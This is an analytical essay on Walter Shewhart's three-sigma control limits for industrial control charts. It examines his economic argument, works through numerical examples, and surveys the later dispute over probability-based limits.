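# Shewhart's three-sigma control limits as an economic rule for when to investigate

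## What a control limit decides

A control chart plots some measure of a process over time, with a line at the measure's average and two more lines, the control limits, above and below it. As long as the points stay between the limits, whoever runs the process leaves it alone. When a point falls outside, they look for the reason. *How did Statistical Quality Control Begin?*, a page of the online handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the chart to Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories. He sketched one in a memorandum of 16 May 1924 and published a book on the subject, *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, in 1931.

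Shewhart set his limits three standard deviations from the average, and he defended that distance by weighing the cost of looking for trouble against the cost of missing it. The distance is still typical in American practice, according to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, and *Sense and sensibility*, a 2018 paper on the rules for reading control charts, also describes it as usual.

### The parts of a chart

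Take any operation that repeats, such as a machine stamping out parts or a clinic seeing patients. At regular intervals someone computes one number from the latest batch of results, for example the fraction of the month's output that failed inspection. That number is the plotted statistic. Each point, once somebody has judged it against the limits, is one look. The centre line stands at the average of the statistic, and the limits stand a chosen number of sigmas away from it:

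control limits = centre line ± t × sigma

Sigma is the standard deviation of the plotted statistic when only ordinary variation is present. Someone has to choose the multiple t, and Shewhart chose t = 3.

Shewhart's method rests on the idea of ordinary variation, which he illustrated with handwriting. A person who tries to write the letter a identically many times will fail, because the paper is a little rough, the pencil lead is uneven, and many other small things disturb the hand. Yet one person's letters vary within a recognisable range, and a stranger's letters would stand out among them. Shewhart called the many small influences behind this steady variation chance causes. An assignable cause comes from outside this ordinary system, and someone can find it and remove it. Later writers call the two common causes and special causes, but "assignable cause" is still in use. *The I′-chart*,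 a paper on control charts in healthcare, explains special cause variation as the sign of a process change "due to an assignable cause".

Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, defined an assignable cause in economic terms, as one that experiment can find "without costing more than it is worth to find it". He accepted the odd consequence that a cause could be assignable today but not tomorrow only because prices had changed.

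The points also have to be plotted in time order. Shewhart had 204 measurements of the electrical resistance of pieces of insulating material. He grouped them in fours in the order of manufacture, plotted the 51 averages, and found points outside the limits. Further research identified assignable causes, which were removed. He then wrote the same 204 numbers on chips, mixed the chips in a bowl, drew them out one at a time and applied the same rule. No point fell outside the limits, because shuffling had spread the measurements from the bad stretches across all the groups.

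Someone using a control chart can make two kinds of mistake. The first is to investigate a false alarm, which is a point that falls outside the limits when no assignable cause is present. The probability of a false alarm at each look is a(t), and each one costs F, the cost of the needless investigation. The second is to do nothing when the process has changed. A shift is a lasting change in the process average due to an assignable cause, and its size d is measured in sigmas. The detection probability w(t) is the chance that a single look produces a signal while the shift is present. The running loss M is the cost of leaving a shift undetected from one look to the next.

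Wider limits cause fewer false alarms but miss more real changes, so no choice of t reduces both mistakes. Inspecting a larger batch for each point can reduce both, because sigma shrinks and the same real change spans more sigmas, but the extra inspection costs money.

A chart with no points outside the limits is weaker evidence of a stable process than it looks. NIST gives the example of 30 points, the first 25 above the centre line and the last five below it. All 30 could be inside the limits, but the change after the 25th would still need explaining. Shewhart thought one would seldom be justified in declaring a process free of assignable causes before at least 25 successive samples of four had passed the test. He observed that assignable causes come and go, so a short record may fall in a gap between them.

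### Control limits and specification limits

A control limit is used to decide when to investigate a process, but newcomers often take it for a standard that the product has to meet. Manufacturers had such standards long before Shewhart. According to him, by about 1870 they were checking parts such as shafts and bearings against an upper and a lower tolerance limit on each dimension. A part outside these limits, also called specification limits, is defective. The limits depend on what the part has to do, and they apply to each part separately.

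Control limits are based on how the process has been behaving. Shewhart also called them action limits, and he stated explicitly that they are not for judging goods already made. In his diagram they lie inside the tolerance limits. A part that falls between a control limit and the tolerance limit on the same side is good enough to ship, but it is still a reason to inspect the machine, to protect the parts it has yet to make.

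A steady process can also be too imprecise for its specification and produce defective items every month without any point crossing a control limit. Searching for an assignable cause would waste time, since there is none. The remedy is a better process or a looser specification.

### Shewhart's two products

Shewhart's example uses twelve months of inspection results for two kinds of apparatus, Type A and Type B. Inspectors had already used the specification to classify each item as good or defective, and the chart plots the fraction defective.

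| Month | A: inspected | A: defective | A: fraction | B: inspected | B: defective | B: fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 527 | 4 | 0.0076 | 169 | 1 | 0.0059 |
| February | 610 | 5 | 0.0082 | 99 | 3 | 0.0303 |
| March | 428 | 5 | 0.0117 | 208 | 1 | 0.0048 |
| April | 400 | 2 | 0.0050 | 196 | 1 | 0.0051 |
| May | 498 | 15 | 0.0301 | 132 | 1 | 0.0076 |
| June | 500 | 3 | 0.0060 | 89 | 1 | 0.0112 |
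| July | 395 | 3 | 0.0076 | 167 | 1 | 0.0060 |
| August | 393 | 2 | 0.0051 | 200 | 1 | 0.0050 |
| September | 625 | 3 | 0.0048 | 171 | 2 | 0.0117 |
| October | 465 | 13 | 0.0280 | 122 | 1 | 0.0082 |
| November | 446 | 5 | 0.0112 | 107 | 3 | 0.0280 |
| December | 510 | 3 | 0.0059 | 132 | 1 | 0.0076 |

A chart of fractions like these is a p-chart. Its sigma comes from the binomial distribution, the distribution of the number of defectives among n items when each item has the same probability p of being defective and the items do not influence one another. The fraction defective then has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). Nobody knows the true p, so the overall fraction defective in the record, written p̄, takes its place:

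control limits = p̄ ± t × √( p̄(1 − p̄) / n )

For Type A, inspectors found 63 defectives among 5,797 items, so p̄ is 0.0109. Shewhart used the average monthly sample size for n, here about 483. Sigma is therefore √(0.0109 × 0.9891 / 483), or 0.0047, and with t = 3 the upper limit is 0.0250. The calculated lower limit is negative, so it is set to zero because a fraction can't be negative. The fractions defective for May and October are above the upper limit, at 4.1 and 3.6 sigmas above the centre line, and the people who investigated them later found at least some of the causes.

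Type B has 17 defectives among 1,792 items, a p̄ of 0.0095. An average month had only about 149 inspections, so sigma is 0.0079 and the upper limit is 0.0333, which no month reaches.

Type B nevertheless has the highest fraction defective in the table, 0.0303 in February, slightly above the 0.0301 that led to an investigation of Type A. The Type B fraction represents three defective items out of 99, where about one was expected, while the Type A fraction represents 15 out of 498, where five or six were expected. Small samples can easily produce high fractions by chance, and the n in the formula allows for that.

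It is important that sigma measures only chance variation. The standard deviation of the twelve Type A fractions is about 0.0088, nearly twice the binomial value, because it includes the variation caused by the two bad months, May and October. Using it would put the upper limit at about 0.037, and both months would fall within the limits. The two months also raise the centre line. Without them, p̄ falls to 0.0072 and the binomial upper limit to 0.0188. Shewhart expected such revisions and wanted the limits narrowed each time someone found and removed an assignable cause.

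The control limits do not determine whether an individual item is defective. In October, 452 of the 465 Type A items passed inspection, and they were as good as any others that passed. The ten months inside the limits produced 35 defective items, which were as defective as those from any other month.

### Moving the limits

With the data fixed, t can vary. The calculations below keep Shewhart's average sample sizes.

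| t | Upper limit, Type A | Type A months outside | Upper limit, Type B | Type B months outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0203 | May, October | 0.0254 | February, November |
| 2.5 | 0.0227 | May, October | 0.0293 | February |
| 3 | 0.0250 | May, October | 0.0333 | none |
| 4 | 0.0297 | May | 0.0412 | none |

Any t from just over 2.6 to about 3.6 would have flagged the same two months for investigation as Shewhart's choice of three. His example therefore doesn't support three over other values in that range.

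Outside that range, the decisions change. At t = 2, investigators would also investigate Type B in February and November, which had three defective items each. Either month would have passed with one fewer defective item.

The choice of n can also determine whether a point falls outside the limits. *P Chart*, a University of Minnesota Morris guide to charting software, describes limits based on either the average sample size or each month's own. November had only 107 Type B inspections, and with its own n it is 1.98 sigmas above the centre line, just inside a limit at t = 2. February is still outside, at 2.14 sigmas.

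The table can't show how quickly the limits detect a real problem, since nobody knows whether anything was wrong with Type B in February. Suppose an assignable cause doubled the defect rate of each product and kept it doubled. That would be a shift of 2.3 sigmas for Type A but only 1.2 for Type B, whose samples are smaller. At t = 3, the point for an average month would fall outside the limits only if there were at least thirteen defectives for Type A, or at least five for Type B. Under the binomial distribution, the chance of that each month is about 26 per cent for Type A and 15 per cent for Type B. The doubled rate would therefore last, on average, about four months before the Type A chart signalled and more than six before the Type B chart did.

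At t = 2, the detection probabilities rise to about 60 per cent for Type A and 31 per cent for Type B, and the average wait drops to under two months and a little over three months respectively. But chance alone would trigger an investigation in roughly one trouble-free month in twenty. Whether the faster detection is worth the extra false alarms depends on F, M and the shift rate s (the probability that a shift begins between one check and the next), none of which can be determined from inspection counts alone.

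## Shewhart's argument for limits set by cost

Shewhart defended t = 3 in about three pages of his 1931 book. He gave no values for F, M or s there, and he appealed to experience to say where the costs balance. His argument for balancing the costs is sound, but he gave little evidence for choosing three in particular.

### From significance to cost

The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (2008), an entry by Churchill Eisenhart, traces the control chart to a factory problem at Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for the Bell System. Around 1920 the company learned that repeatedly adjusting a process to correct its departures from the average could make the output more variable.

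Adjusting a steady process to correct chance errors can make its output more variable. Suppose that after every part, the operator of a steady machine moves the setting by the whole of that part's error, in the opposite direction. Because the error came from chance, the setting is now wrong by that amount. The next part has its own chance error plus the mistaken correction for the last one. These two errors are independent and of the same typical size, so the variance (the square of the standard deviation) doubles. Western Electric needed to know when to act and when to leave a process alone, and it gave Shewhart the problem.

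So needless action counted as harmful from the start, because an operator who adjusts a steady machine damages the next parts. This harm is different from the F of Shewhart's later argument.

Shewhart's memorandum of May 1924 contains no cost argument. Hunter's *The First Control Chart* reprints the text, in which Shewhart proposed a form of inspection report to show whether the variations in the percentage of defective apparatus "are significant", which he explained as showing "whether or not the product is satisfactory". He called the underlying theory somewhat involved and said he had started a series of memoranda about it. LIMSWiki's *Control chart* quotes his boss, George Edwards, who remembered a single page that "set forth all of the essential principles". Edwards may be right about the chart, but his recollection isn't evidence that the cost argument dates from 1924. The remark about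 satisfactory product fits badly with Shewhart's later view that control limits are not for judging goods already made.

The papers that followed also started from chance. The abstract of Shewhart's *Quality Control Charts* (1926) begins with a manufacturer who cannot make all units identical and settles for a uniform, controlled product. In *Quality Control* (1927) he defined a controlled product as one whose deviations from the average are no larger than chance can account for. Economy is a benefit of statistical methods, according to the abstract, because they make possible "the most economical control" of quality once the manufacturer has set a standard. The abstract does not tie the width of the limits to a cost.

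The word "economic" appears in Shewhart's titles from 1928, when he published "Economic Aspects of Engineering Applications of Statistical Methods". Two Bell Laboratories reprints followed in 1929, the 31-page *Control of quality of manufactured product* in March and the 111-page *Basis for economic control of quality* in October. A 1930 article has almost the same title as the 1931 book. The titles don't show whether he had already derived the limits from costs. The chart and the question of significance date from 1924, economy was a stated aim by 1927, and the balance of costs was in print by 1931. This is compatible with Shewhart's 1939 lectures, where he wrote that statistical theory introduced the two control limits in 1924.

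### The argument of 1931

Let P be the probability that the plotted statistic falls inside the limits when only chance causes are present. The false-alarm probability a(t) is then 1 − P.

Shewhart first considered an ideal case in which the exact distribution of the statistic is known and has a lowest and a highest possible value. The limits could then go at those two values, so P would equal one and any point outside them would prove that something had changed. However, he noted that people seldom know the distribution in enough detail to set limits this way.

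This is truer of some statistics than of others. Shewhart wrote that averages, even of only four measurements, follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) quite closely whatever the distribution of the single measurements. But his argument didn't depend on this objection. The normal curve has no end points, so any finite limits cut off part of it. Someone who knew the distribution perfectly could calculate P for each pair of limits but would still have to decide which P they wanted.

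Shewhart added that even perfect limits couldn't prove that a process was free of trouble, because a process can change and still stay inside them, as in NIST's example of the 30 points. So P is not the probability that a process is free of trouble, and some trouble will go unnoticed wherever the limits are set.

From this Shewhart concluded that the limits must have an empirical basis, and that it seems reasonable to choose them so that P is "economic". But a reader could accept the argument up to this point and still choose P by convention, for example by allowing one false alarm in a thousand checks.

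Shewhart's argument for setting limits by cost rests on what he thought the limits were for. More than a hundred pages earlier, he had written that when a point falls outside them, looking for an assignable cause should be "worth while", so the limits have to take costs into account. But the earlier passage mentions only one of the two mistakes, searching needlessly, and asks for limits that do not waste too much time on it. That aim alone would favour limits so wide that nobody ever searches. The later passage adds the loss from trouble that goes unnoticed.

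The expected number of false alarms in N looks at a process with no assignable cause is (1 − P)N. Suppose a manufacturer charts thirty products monthly, for 360 looks a year. If the statistics are normally distributed, three-sigma limits produce about one false alarm a year across all thirty charts, and two-sigma limits about sixteen. Wider limits reduce spending on searches prompted by false alarms but let real shifts run longer, so the cheapest limit lies between very narrow and very wide.

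Shewhart argues convincingly that an economic limit exists, but he doesn't locate it. He gave a formula for the number of needless searches but described missed trouble only in words. To calculate how much trouble would be missed, he would have needed to know how large the shifts are and how often they start. He admitted that any value of P found this way would be an approximation.

Shewhart also relied on a postulate from much earlier in the book, that people can find and remove assignable causes. He wrote that this had merely seemed reasonable less than ten years before, but that by 1931 there was abundant evidence for it. The postulate matters because a signal saves money only if the search that follows it succeeds. Where searches often fail even though the trouble is real, a signal is worth less, and the cheapest limits are wider.

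### One multiple for every chart

The next step is the weakest. Shewhart thought it "conceivable" that each quality characteristic has its own economic value of P, but he wrote, without explaining why, that it is "obviously necessary" to adopt one value acceptable for practically all of them.

Shewhart probably chose a shared limit because of the number of charts. He counted 201 parts in a telephone instrument and about 110,000 more in the line and equipment connecting one telephone to another. The factories made millions of most of these parts every year. A separate economic limit for each part would have required separate estimates of F, M and s, which also cost money. A shared limit is more economical if using it loses less money than the estimates would cost.

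This would justify a common rule as company policy, but it would not show that three sigma is the cheapest limit for any particular part. The justification depends on how quickly costs rise as t moves away from its best value, which Shewhart didn't examine. It also doesn't explain why a company should use only one value of t. A company could easily use two or three, with narrower limits where a missed shift is dangerous, as it could be for a car's steering rod or an aeroplane's propeller. Shewhart gave both as examples of products that nobody can test without destroying them.

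He did leave one way to adapt a chart to the product, which is the size of the sample. For a chart of averages he gave a rule for the number of items needed to detect a change of a given size:

n = (2t × standard deviation of single items / change in the average)²

With three-sigma limits (t = 3), samples of 36 are needed to detect a change as large as the standard deviation of single items. The average of 36 items has a sigma one-sixth as large as that standard deviation, so the change appears on the chart as a shift of six sigmas. Shewhart put the probability of detecting it at about 0.99. Detecting a change half as large with the same probability requires samples of 144.

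A manufacturer worried about missing trouble can keep t at three and inspect more items. A shared multiple is therefore less rigid than it first seems, although narrower limits might reduce the same risk at lower cost.

Shewhart also set out to find one value of P but ended with one value of t, and the two are equivalent only if every statistic has a distribution of the same shape. In his example of monthly defects in two products, three-sigma limits under the binomial distribution give a false alarm in about 0.3 per cent of checks for Type A and about 1.4 per cent for Type B, where the samples are smaller. Even if 0.3 per cent is economic for Type A, it would take an argument about costs to show that 1.4 per cent is economic for Type B.

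Shewhart made a similar compromise over symmetry. He thought the economic limits were probably not equally far from the centre line, and that it would be more reasonable to place them so that chance puts as many points above the upper limit as below the lower one. But that requires detailed knowledge of the distribution, which people seldom have or want to pay for. He therefore put both limits t sigmas from the centre line.

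### Chebyshev's inequality

Having given up on knowing the distribution, Shewhart turned to a theorem that holds without it. Chebyshev's inequality, named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, puts a floor under P:

P > 1 − 1/t²

At most 1/t² of the values can lie more than t sigmas from the mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and any value more than t sigmas away has a squared distance of more than t² times the variance. If such values made up more than 1/t² of the total, they alone would push the average squared distance above the variance, which is impossible.

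The table compares this floor with the values for a normal distribution, using the 360 looks a year from the example above.

| t | P, any distribution | Most false alarms a year | P, normal distribution | False alarms a year, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 0.750 | 90 | 0.9545 | 16 |
| 3 | above 0.889 | 40 | 0.9973 | 1 |
| 4 | above 0.938 | 22 | 0.9999 | 0.02 |

At three sigma, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that fewer than one check in nine will produce a false alarm. With daily checks, that could mean forty needless investigations a year, which would reflect poorly on the method. A manufacturer who had only this guarantee might well want wider limits.

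Chebyshev's inequality doesn't determine t either. Its lower bound on the probability that a point falls within the limits keeps rising as t increases, and it doesn't account for detection. If the centre line and sigma are right, it does put a ceiling on the false-alarm rate, even for a very oddly shaped distribution. Shewhart wrote immediately after stating the inequality that the choice of t was still open. He then settled it in one sentence: "Experience indicates that t = 3 seems to be an acceptable economic value."

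### The experience behind three sigma

Shewhart wrote that only evidence that a criterion works can justify it, not its "fine ancestry of highbrow statistical theorems." He was satisfied if a criterion appeared to work in most cases. This is a reasonable test of whether a chart is useful, but it requires much less than showing that one multiple of sigma costs less than the others.

Shewhart's largest body of evidence came from about thirty typical items used in the telephone plant, made in lots running into the millions each year. Engineers charted the monthly fraction defective and looked for assignable causes when a point fell outside the limits. In 1923–24 he rated the items 68 per cent controlled, with an average of 1.4 per cent defective. By the latter part of 1926 control had risen to 84 per cent, and the average for 1926 was 0.8 per cent defective.

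This large improvement means 6,000 fewer defective pieces a year for an item made a million times a year. Shewhart credited it to the removal of assignable causes, but he reported no comparable group of items made without charts, so other changes in the factories may have contributed. He also didn't report how many investigations were made, how many found nothing, or what any of them cost. The figures suggest that looking for assignable causes saved money, but they don't show whether limits at 2.5 or 3.5 sigmas would have saved more.

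Shewhart wrote that this evidence was also weak because it was one-sided. It showed that people can find causes when points fall outside the limits, but not that they fail to find them when points fall inside. He offered two further cases to supply the missing evidence.

The first was the follow-up to the 204 insulation measurements. After the researchers removed the causes they had found, they took another series, and all the averages fell within the limits. They kept searching anyway because the material was important, but found no further causes. This is the best single piece of evidence in the book because the researchers actually carried out a search that was unwarranted under the limits, though it is only one case.

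The second was Robert Millikan's measurements of the charge on the electron. Millikan had taken great care to remove disturbances, and when Shewhart charted the results, every point lay inside the limits, which is consistent with the belief that no assignable cause remained. But every point would also have fallen inside wider limits, so the data can't show that three sigma is better than four.

The original 204 measurements allow the comparison that Shewhart left out. The table below sets limits at different multiples of sigma for the 51 averages of four. The overall mean is 4,498 megohms, and Shewhart's estimate of the chance variation gives a sigma of 164. The last column shows the number of averages expected outside the limits by chance alone, if averages of four are normally distributed.

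| t | Limits, megohms | Averages outside, of 51 | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,170 to 4,826 | 17 | 2.3 |
| 2.5 | 4,088 to 4,909 | 13 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4,006 to 4,991 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 3.5 | 3,924 to 5,073 | 6 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 3,842 to 5,155 | 3 | 0.003 |

Every multiple in the table would have led to an investigation. The third average is the first to fall outside the limits at every multiple, so narrower limits would not have given an earlier warning. The trouble in this material was so large that the choice of t hardly mattered. At three sigma, eight averages fell outside and two more were inside the lower limit by less than two megohms, so the difference between eight points outside and ten is small.

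As with the Type A fractions, the estimate of sigma matters as much as the choice of t. Shewhart estimated sigma as 328 megohms from the variation within the groups of four, while the standard deviation of all 204 measurements together is 465 megohms. With the larger figure, only two averages would have fallen outside the three-sigma limits. Using that figure has the same effect as inadvertently raising t from 3 to about 4.25 while keeping Shewhart's estimate.

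He also tested the rule on samples from known populations, where any point outside the limits would be a false alarm. He took 25 samples of four from each of three artificial populations, one normal, one rectangular (every value in a range equally likely) and one shaped like a right triangle. When he charted the averages and standard deviations, every point lay inside the three-sigma limits. Chebyshev's inequality would have allowed as many as eight of the 75 averages to fall outside. The experiment is small, but it suggests that the false-alarm rate in practice is far below that maximum even when the population isn't normal. At two sigma, three or four of the 75 averages would probably have been false alarms, so the experiment is some evidence against much narrower limits, although it doesn't measure what a false alarm costs.

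Outside the telephone industry, Shewhart charted 36 weeks of stale-bread returns at ten bakeries in one metropolitan district. The bakery with the lowest returns, 1.99 per cent, was also the best controlled, with the fewest points outside its limits. A well-run bakery might do well on both measures for reasons unrelated to control charts.

The book describes other cases in which a signal led to a discovery, including one about the depth to which preservative penetrated telephone poles at seven treating plants. In none of the cases described here did a point outside the limits prompt a search that found nothing. F is supposed to cover the cost of such searches. Without a count of them, nobody can tell whether needless searches were rare because the limits were well placed or because so many processes had real problems that almost any signal was likely to be a true one.

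Later writers described the economic basis for three-sigma limits more confidently than Shewhart did in his 1931 book. In the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, Eisenhart wrote that Shewhart had found, from a wide range of industrial processes, that three-sigma limits gave an approximate economic balance between the two kinds of mistake. Shewhart may well have formed that judgment from years at Western Electric and Bell Laboratories, but in the book he wrote only that three "seems to be" acceptable, and he gave no cost records to support it.

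### Short records and several statistics at once

In one place Shewhart did use costs to decide how many false alarms to accept. When a chart has very few points, the estimates of the centre line and sigma are poor, and limits calculated from them may be too narrow. He estimated that such a chart might falsely indicate trouble perhaps five times in 100 instead of three times in 1,000. He accepted the increase, writing that in almost every instance "we can well afford to take this added precaution against overlooking ...".

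This false-alarm rate is about seventeen times as high, and he defended it on the grounds that missing trouble would be worse. But if a rate of five in 100 is acceptable when data are scarce, why not when they are plentiful? Limits at about two sigma would give that rate on any chart of normally distributed data.

One possible answer is that a short record involves few looks. At a false-alarm rate of five in 100, two looks produce an average of 0.1 false alarms, while 360 looks produce 18. Shewhart also observed that the early stages of production usually contain causes of trouble that inspectors have to weed out. A signal is worth more when a shift is more likely. Both points are reasonable, but the second implies that the economic multiple should change as a process matures. Shewhart nevertheless kept t at three throughout.

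A footnote to the same passage covers both kinds of error. F. W. Winters, with whom Shewhart had written a paper in 1928, had calculated how often the rule would detect a difference between two groups of measurements. It would succeed only 4 per cent of the time with samples of four and group averages one standard deviation of single items apart, and 97 per cent of the time with samples of twenty and averages two standard deviations apart. The probability of a needless search was 0.0085 in the first case, well below Shewhart's rough five in 100, and 0.00014 in the second. Someone could have compared different limits by attaching costs to numbers like these, but the footnote gives only the probabilities.

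Shewhart also wrote that when any one of several statistics can start a search, the limits should make the overall probability of a search economic. With three-sigma limits, the chance of a false alarm at each check is 0.27 per cent for one normal statistic. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to 2.7 per cent for ten independent normal statistics and about 24 per cent for a hundred.

Shewhart was less strict in practice. To judge the tensile strength of steel strand from two suppliers, he charted both the average and the standard deviation of each sample, with three-sigma limits on each. When nothing has changed, the probability that both values stay within their limits is 0.9946, so the two charts together give twice as many false alarms as one. He could have kept the joint probability at 0.9973 by drawing an ellipse around the usual pairs of values, or by setting the limits on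 the two charts at about 3.2 sigmas. Shewhart considered the ellipse but chose the two charts with three-sigma limits because they were easier to use and gave much the same results.

The joint rule applies when several statistics lead to the same search, such as two that describe the strength of one batch of strand. If each chart covers a different machine and a signal concerns only that machine, each chart has its own balance between false alarms and missed shifts, and adding another chart does not change it.

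### Action limits in the 1939 lectures

In his lectures published in 1939, Shewhart kept the economic purpose and made the limits part of a longer procedure. Whoever runs the process decides in advance how to look for clues in the data, how to divide the measurements into small groups, which statistics and limits to use, what to do when a point falls outside the limits, and how much data must pass the test before they treat the process as controlled. The argument about costs mainly concerns the choice of limits, but a company will find it hard to estimate F if it has never decided what an investigation involves.

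Shewhart also explained the reason for the limits more directly, writing that statistical theory would have nothing to add if economy and assurance of quality gave no reason to go beyond ordinary tolerance limits.

One of Shewhart's examples shows a loss that a count of defective parts would miss. A product contains a stack of sixteen washers, each of which may differ from its intended thickness by up to h. Designers used to add the tolerances, so they had to allow for an error of 16h in the stack. If the process is under control and centred on the intended thickness, thick and thin washers partly cancel out. The standard deviation of the stack is then four times that of a single washer, and an allowance of about 4h is usually enough.

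The narrower allowance depends on a steady average. If an assignable cause makes every washer slightly thicker, the added thickness doesn't cancel out, and the stack grows by sixteen times the change. Each washer may still pass inspection while the finished stacks no longer fit. M therefore has to include the assemblies that fail because their designer relied on the average staying the same.

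## Whether an economic limit differs from a probability test

Shewhart wanted limits that make a probability "economic", so readers have interpreted his rule both as a judgement about cost and as a statistical test. Both interpretations can lead to the same limits, but people choose the numbers differently under each. This matters when two processes have different costs or when the plotted statistic isn't normally distributed.

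### Two ways to choose a limit

Setting probability limits requires choosing a false-alarm probability and assuming a distribution for the plotted statistic when only chance causes act. The limits are the two values that leave half the chosen probability in each tail. With a normal distribution and a probability of one in a thousand in each tail, they lie 3.09 sigmas from the centre line.

Setting an economic limit requires estimating what false alarms and missed shifts cost, how often shifts begin and how large they are, and then choosing the limits with the lowest expected cost. The false-alarm probability is a result of this calculation rather than an input.

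A reader can't tell from a multiple such as t = 3 which method produced it, and often neither did. JMP's *How are control limits calculated for the different Shewhart control charts?*, a page of software documentation, gives formulas for limits at a chosen multiple, three by default, and for limits at a stated probability. A user can apply either without thinking about costs.

Anyone who knows the distribution can convert either kind of limit into the other, because each multiple t of sigma then has exactly one false-alarm probability. Every economic limit is therefore also a probability limit, though perhaps for a probability nobody would have chosen in advance.

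British statisticians based their control limits on probability. According to Shaw, in *Statistical Process Control*, the British statistician Dudding was working along similar lines to Shewhart in the late 1920s, and the British Standards Institution published its first standard on quality control, E. S. Pearson's BS 600, in 1935. Dudding and W. J. Jennett revised part of it in 1942 as *Quality Control Charts*. NIST notes that statisticians in the United Kingdom still generally prefer probability limits. SQC Online's *About Control Charts* gives the American standard as three sigma, with 0.27 per cent false alarms, and the British as 3.09 sigma, with 0.2 per cent, both for normal distributions.

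The difference is small in practice. In a year of 360 looks at steady processes, the American limits produce about 0.97 false alarms and the British limits about 0.72. A two-sigma shift lasts an average of 6.3 looks before the American limits signal and 7.3 before the British limits do. Few companies know F and M well enough to choose between the two sets of limits.

Shewhart made a similar comparison in lectures he gave in 1938 and published in 1939, using the 204 insulation measurements. He applied his three-sigma rule and also the analysis of variance, a standard significance test for differences between groups, at a probability level of 0.01. Both methods indicated assignable causes when he divided the measurements into 51 groups of four or four groups of 51, but neither did with two groups of 102. The methods agreed for all three groupings, though this is a single data set with unusually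 large disturbances.

### Deming, Wheeler and Neave

W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who edited those lectures for publication, accepted in *Out of the Crisis* that the calculation of control limits is based on probability theory. But he thought it wrong to put any number on the chance that a signal is false, or that a chart misses a real cause, because no process is steady except in artificial demonstrations with random numbers. He also denied that the rules for reading a chart are tests of the hypothesis that a process is stable.

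In *Shewhart and the Probability Approach* (2015), Wheeler and Neave quote these passages and argue that calculating a false-alarm probability requires an exactly stable process, the shape of its distribution, and its true average and standard deviation. People have only estimates of the average and standard deviation. They can't know the shape without a long record of stable operation, and the way to find out whether a process has been stable is to chart it. Anyone who fits a distribution first has assumed the stability that the chart was supposed to test. Wheeler and Neave add that a process has no distribution while it is behaving erratically, so there is no probability to calculate.

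Wheeler and Neave blame Pearson, who recalled in 1967 that he had seen "scope for sharpening the statistical procedures" in Shewhart's work. They say he confused limits of fixed width with limits of fixed coverage, which enclose a stated share of a distribution. In their view, this confusion does practical harm because users are told that their data must be normally distributed or must be transformed before charting, and both instructions are completely wrong.

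The circularity is a real problem for a process that nobody has charted before. Someone who fits a normal curve to the first twenty results from a new machine has no good reason to believe the one-in-a-thousand probability it gives. However, three-sigma limits from the same results also depend on a sigma estimated from a process that may be unstable. To address this, Shewhart estimated sigma from the variation within small groups, which works just as well for limits at 3.09 sigmas.

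How much Deming's point about unsteady processes matters depends on how unsteady the process is. If the average of a normally distributed statistic shifts by a tenth of a sigma, a negligible amount in practice, its probability of falling outside three-sigma limits rises only from the textbook 0.27 per cent to 0.28. If the average instead varies from sample to sample with a standard deviation of half a sigma, and the estimate of sigma leaves out this variation, the probability rises to about 0.73 per cent, nearly three times the textbook figure.

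Shewhart defined an assignable cause economically, as one worth the cost of finding. A false alarm is then a signal that leads to a search not worth making, so the term has a meaning even in a process where some small disturbance is always present. Wheeler and Neave come close to this when they write that people need guidance on which disturbances are troublesome enough to deserve attention.

If nobody may attach a probability to a false alarm, the economic argument is weakened too, not only the probability limits. Wheeler and Neave hold, as they wrote in *Shewhart's Charts and The Probability Approach* (1996), that the realistic aim is to minimise the overall loss from both mistakes. In *Why Three-Sigma Limits?*, Wheeler credits Shewhart with realising that one can regulate the frequencies of both mistakes to minimise that loss. But the loss from false alarms is the cost of each one, F,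 multiplied by how often they happen. William Levinson made the same point in a comment on Flaig's *Myth or Mythunderstanding* (2011), an article about the economic design of control charts. He wrote that a cost calculation requires accurate knowledge of both risks, and that this is a reason to model non-normal processes with non-normal distributions. Without figures for the two risks, nobody can say that three sigma costs less than two or four.

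Wheeler and Neave would answer that three sigma rests on experience and needs no calculation. Experience could settle the matter if someone had counted the fruitless searches and late discoveries at several different limits. Those counts would be frequencies, which are exact enough for the cost argument. Shewhart's 1931 book doesn't supply these counts, as the previous section explained.

Wheeler and Neave also write that three-sigma limits filter out more than 98 per cent of the probable noise under just about any realistic probability model. If so, fewer than two looks in a hundred produce a false alarm, and needless investigations cost less than 0.02F per look. This rough ceiling is useful to a company that doesn't know its distribution. It is also a statement about the false-alarm probability, so their view is easier to defend as a claim that this probability is uncertain within a range.

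Engineers in Shewhart's own company also used probabilities. Western Electric's handbook derives a set of tests for unnatural patterns from probability calculations, and tells users to apply them to every control chart so that everyone interprets the charts the same way.

### Shewhart's view in his published lectures

Shewhart's lectures give some support to both sides. He repeated that experience has to justify a criterion of control, this time so that people would not confuse it with a test of statistical significance. In a significance test, he wrote, someone makes an "arbitrary choice of probability" and deduces the limits from an assumed distribution. A point outside control limits instead leads to the claim that an assignable cause is present in the factory, and someone has to look for it.

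An economic limit differs from a probability test in what people do next. A point outside the limits prompts a search for a cause, and the search produces evidence about the limits as well as the process. If repeated searches find nothing, either the limits are too narrow for that process or the searchers are missing the causes. A statistician who rejects a hypothesis about a finished experiment often gets no such feedback.

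Shewhart also described his limits in terms of probability. One of his four requirements for a criterion was that the chance of looking for causes that aren't there should stay below some prescribed value. The limits he used most often kept that chance to about three in 1,000 samples, for a normally distributed statistic in a controlled process. He wrote that the choice of the prescribed value depends largely on how costly the needless searches are. Since he knew of no exact basis for the choice, he considered the simple published rules satisfactory.

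His objection to exact probability limits was narrower than Deming's. He thought such limits are of little use to engineers who are still removing assignable causes, because the assumptions behind the calculation don't yet hold. The calculated probability also covers only needless searches, which are a secondary concern at that stage. He wrote that avoiding too many false alarms becomes important as the process approaches control.

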